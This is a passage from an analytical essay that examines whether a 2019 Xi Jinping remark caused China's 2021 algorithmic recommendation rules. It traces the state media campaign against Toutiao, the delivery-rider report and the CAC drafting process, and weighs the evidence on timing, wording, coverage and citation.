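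Sheehan's reasons for thinking so are partly indirect. Xi personally cancelled the share sale of the finance company Ant Group and tied himself to the zero-COVID policy, but state media had not described him as directing the AI rules. The rules also lack the uncompromising style that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. The history in Sheehan's second paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), is better evidence.

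### The campaign against Toutiao

Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐), which is in the title of the 2021 Provisions, back through state media. Articles that used it became more frequent and more hostile in late 2016 and early 2017.

In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was a neutral platform. Its algorithm matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. Zhang did not want to teach users values, and he rejected the suggestion that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the People's Daily replied, without naming the company, that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

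The newspaper returned to the subject in July 2017 with a commentary titled "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", which China Media Project translated. The writer, Lu Hong, granted that algorithms could make journalists pay more attention to their readers, but complained that apps were using them to push low-quality content. From 18 to 20 September the newspaper's website published three more articles, one a day:

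- The first blamed editors' loss of control for vulgar content. A robot now chose the stories, and by the account of Laskai, in *Arguing with Robots*, the writer's complaint was that it cared only about attracting users.
- The second was about filter bubbles. TechNode (2017) reported that it attacked Toutiao's slogan, "only the news you care about are headlines".
- The third accused Toutiao of infringing copyright. It ended by asking companies for self-discipline and the government for better regulations.

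So a Party outlet was publicly asking for regulation sixteen months before Xi's speech.

These apps had real problems. An employee of one of Toutiao's competitors told Sheehan that whenever monthly users dipped, the team put more sexual content into the feeds. But Sheehan thinks the Party's main worry was control. When a newspaper or website gave a story prominence, officials could hold a person responsible, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. A friend of Laskai's liked the app because it filtered out the "brainwashing media", by which he meant state media.

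The punishments began in December 2017, when the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app replaced its Society Channel with one named after Xi's "New Era". In January 2018 ByteDance held a public event to explain how its algorithm worked, but the penalties continued. China Central Television accused Toutiao in March of showing users dubious medical advertisements, and in April the authorities had it removed from app stores for three weeks. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the order also covered three other apps. The media regulator then shut down another ByteDance product, a joke-sharing app that had 17 million users according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018).

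Zhang apologised at about four in the morning on 11 April. In the letter, which China Media Project published in both languages, he said he had overemphasised technology and failed to see that socialist core values must lead it. He promised to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and to distribute more material from "authoritative" media, meaning the Party's. He also promised to strengthen the role of the editor-in-chief, though he had said in 2016 that Toutiao did not need one.

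### From a technical committee to the 2021 Provisions

In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. In its first year the committee covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and software for detecting illegal content. It drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their choices and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommenders in news and finance, and by 2020 the alliance was certifying news recommenders.

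The CAC's content provisions followed in December 2019, and then COVID-19 slowed the work. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published a five-year outline on building a society based on the rule of law. Its long list of internet problems that needed legislation included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan calls it the first policy document in which the Party specifically sought measures on either, and credits the CAC with getting its concerns onto the list. That is plausible, but the outline came from the top of the Party, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the CAC persuaded the leaders or the leaders instructed the CAC.

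The rules on workers have a much clearer origin. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long report on food delivery riders, which drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists. The algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98% of the market, set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic. The report caused a public outcry, and Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm".

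The CAC's draft the following month included a clause on workers. It became Article 20 of the final text, which requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu report and the outcry had led to the clause. At one point he lists Article 20 among the additions made after the draft, but DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) already includes the duty as Article 17. The final version added explicit rights to pay, rest and holidays.

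Sheehan's account of the competition clause also needs a small correction. Article 15 of the final text bars companies from using algorithms to restrict other providers unreasonably or to engage in monopolistic behaviour. Sheehan attributes this addition to the market regulator, which was pursuing large platforms at the time and co-signed the final version but not the draft. But the August draft already prohibited "improper competition" and self-preferencing, in a few words near the end of Article 13, so the regulator probably got a short prohibition expanded into a separate article.

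Article 21 forbids platforms from using what they know about customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Sheehan connects this, too, with the campaign against large platforms, which he says Xi's promise of "common prosperity" helped to drive. If he is right, Xi also influenced the economic parts of the rules, but through a slogan unrelated to news.

The drafters also dropped the fine for failing to present mainstream content, which could have reached 30,000 yuan under the August draft. This would be slightly odd if they saw steering algorithms by mainstream values as the core of the project, although other laws may well provide stricter penalties.

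Other writers emphasise different causes. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, interviewed for *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers 2021), took the draft as a signal that technology companies would no longer get special treatment. A 2022 Chinese commentary, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, starts from users' annoyance with apps that seem to read their minds. Its writer notes that researchers abroad had already proposed algorithm audits and an off switch. A legal commentary that CSIS also translated begins with the Personal Information Protection Law, which introduced the concept of automated decision-making. China adopted that law a week before the CAC published its draft.

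### Two meanings of "root"

Neither of Sheehan's papers mentions the January 2019 remark. His example of Xi setting direction is a 2018 speech on keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. The omission means little, because Sheehan was tracing the term 算法推荐, and a search for it would have missed Xi's clause, which has only 算法.

His account may also be more compatible with the remark's importance than it first appears. Calling the remark a root of the rules could mean that it caused them, so that without it China would have had no such rules or noticeably different ones. It could also mean that the remark authorised or framed work officials were already doing, by giving them political cover and a phrase to describe it.

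Sheehan's view conflicts only with the first claim. A leader who sets the general direction is doing roughly what the second claim describes, and Brussee's argument about a shared framework requires nothing stronger. Permission can also be a cause if officials could not have acted without it. But the CAC had punished Toutiao before Xi made the remark, so it did not need the remark to act against an algorithm.

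The two claims call for different evidence. Four tests help to separate them, although none is decisive.

### Timing

| Step | Date | Before or after 25 January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People's Daily articles against algorithmic news | December 2016 to September 2017 | Before |
| Action against Toutiao and Zhang's apology | December 2017 to April 2018 | Before |
| Xi's call for laws on AI | 31 October 2018 | Before |
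| Industry standards for reviewing short videos | Early January 2019 | Before |
| The CAC's technical committee | "Early 2019" | Unclear |
| Provisions on online content | December 2019 | After |
| Renwu report on riders | September 2020 | After |
| Central Committee outline | December 2020 | After |
| Draft and final algorithm rules | August and December 2021 | After |

The whole Toutiao campaign and the first public request for regulation came before the remark, so it cannot have caused them. Officials and industry bodies were also already tightening control of video platforms. The short-video standards, which China Media Project (2019) described about two weeks before the speech, included a hundred grounds for rejecting content and required at least one reviewer for every thousand videos posted a day.

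The state's general rules on recommendation algorithms all came after the speech. Before it, there had been editorials, summonses and app bans. This timing fits the causal claim but doesn't establish it, since the same gap would appear if the CAC had simply needed two years to turn a crackdown into a regulation. The committee's date might have helped to settle the matter, but Sheehan doesn't give the month. Even a February date would be hard to interpret, because the clause did not appear in print until March.

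The October 2018 entry also makes it harder to trace the rules to a single statement by Xi. At that session, according to DigiChina's translation, Xi asked for laws, regulations, institutions and ethical principles to ensure the healthy development of AI. He said nothing about the values in a news feed, but unlike in the January clause, he asked for legislation.

### Wording

Xi was repeating an existing line if Party media had already applied "mainstream values" to algorithms, but the 2017 articles don't establish that they had. Lu Hong wanted algorithms to serve "news of true value", and Laskai, TechNode and Sheehan describe the September series as being about editors, filter bubbles and copyright.

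The idea was in circulation by 2018, when People's Daily published the commentary that the South China Morning Post cited. In his apology that April, Zhang wrote that technology must be guided by socialist core values (技术必须要用社会主义核心价值观来引导). Xi's clause, that mainstream value orientation should be used to steer "algorithms", has nearly the same structure, with the official values as the instrument and the technology as the thing to control. Xi's verb and his exact phrase for the values may still have been new.

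Article 6 of the 2021 Provisions tells companies to "disseminate positive energy" (传播正能量), and the same five characters appear in Zhang's letter of apology. Presumably no one at the CAC took the phrase from Zhang. He and the drafters were both using stock Party language, which could also explain the six characters that Article 6 shares with Xi's clause. A match in wording shows that two texts share a political vocabulary, which gives some support to the claim about framing and very little to the claim about cause.

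### Coverage

The third test is how much of the regulation the remark could explain even if it had been decisive. The table sorts all 35 articles in DigiChina's translation of the final text. An article counts as explainable by the remark if it is mainly about which information algorithms select, promote or suppress.

| Group | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| The remark could explain them | 6, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 6 |
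| The remark could not explain them | 7, 8, 12, 15 to 22 | 11 |
| General principles, scope, supervision, filing and penalties | 1 to 5, 23 to 35 | 18 |

The remark could account for 6 of the 17 articles that set out companies' duties. The other 11 deal with matters such as internal security systems, addiction, competition, the right to switch recommendations off, older users, riders' pay and prices. This count excludes the last group of articles, most of which a regulation on almost any subject would need.

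Some of these placements are debatable. Article 7 lists the review of published information among many other systems, Article 12 encourages platforms to break up runs of similar content, and Article 18 restricts what they show to children. Moving all three would make the count 9 of 17. A strict reader would accept only Articles 6 and 11, which contain the phrase "mainstream value orientation", making it 2 of 17.

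The registry is in the last group, and Sheehan considers it the most consequential part of the rules. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, an expert also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Still, the Party's concern with public opinion shaped the registry's scope.

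Counting the articles treats them as equally important, which they are not. Sheehan considers control over the spread of content the regulation's central goal, and the provisions on users and business practices later additions. Xi's remark could therefore explain only a minority of the duties and still concern the part that mattered most to the Party. But the Toutiao campaign came before the remark and explains that part at least as well, which weakens the causal claim. Article 13 may have another source, since its ban on generating fake news parallels a 2019 rule that the CAC wrote with deepfakes in mind.

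### Citation

The last test is whether people involved in the rules credit the remark. Chinese officials and scholars customarily cite the leader, so a citation is weak evidence that his words caused anything. At a national propaganda conference less than three weeks before the speech, Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, called Xi's thinking the "program of action" for propaganda work in general. On that view, almost any later measure on news or online opinion carries out Xi's wishes. Zhang's apology also contains Xi's catchphrases, including the "four consciousnesses", a formula about loyalty to the Party and its leader. These phrases show that Zhang was submitting, but they hardly show that Xi's formula had changed how he thought about software.

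Academic articles follow the same custom, and scholars who need a suitable quotation from Xi have many to choose from. Wan cites the 2019 clause, while Jiang Junming (2024), in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略*, an article on recommendation algorithms in the same journal, opens with a different one, about the internet as the front line of ideological struggle.

Citing Xi is so common that a missing citation is more informative than one that appears. The CAC's main explanation of the rules does not quote the remark, and the September 2021 guiding opinions cite a different part of Xi's thought. This is some evidence that the remark did not cause the rules, and weaker evidence that it was not their official justification, though officials may have preferred a broader or newer formula.

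Testimony from people involved in the drafting would be far better evidence than any citation. Sheehan has such testimony for the clause on riders, because advisers told him what had prompted it. No comparable testimony has turned up for Xi's remark, but those advisers may not have been able to give it, because people who help write individual articles don't necessarily know why senior officials wanted a regulation at all.
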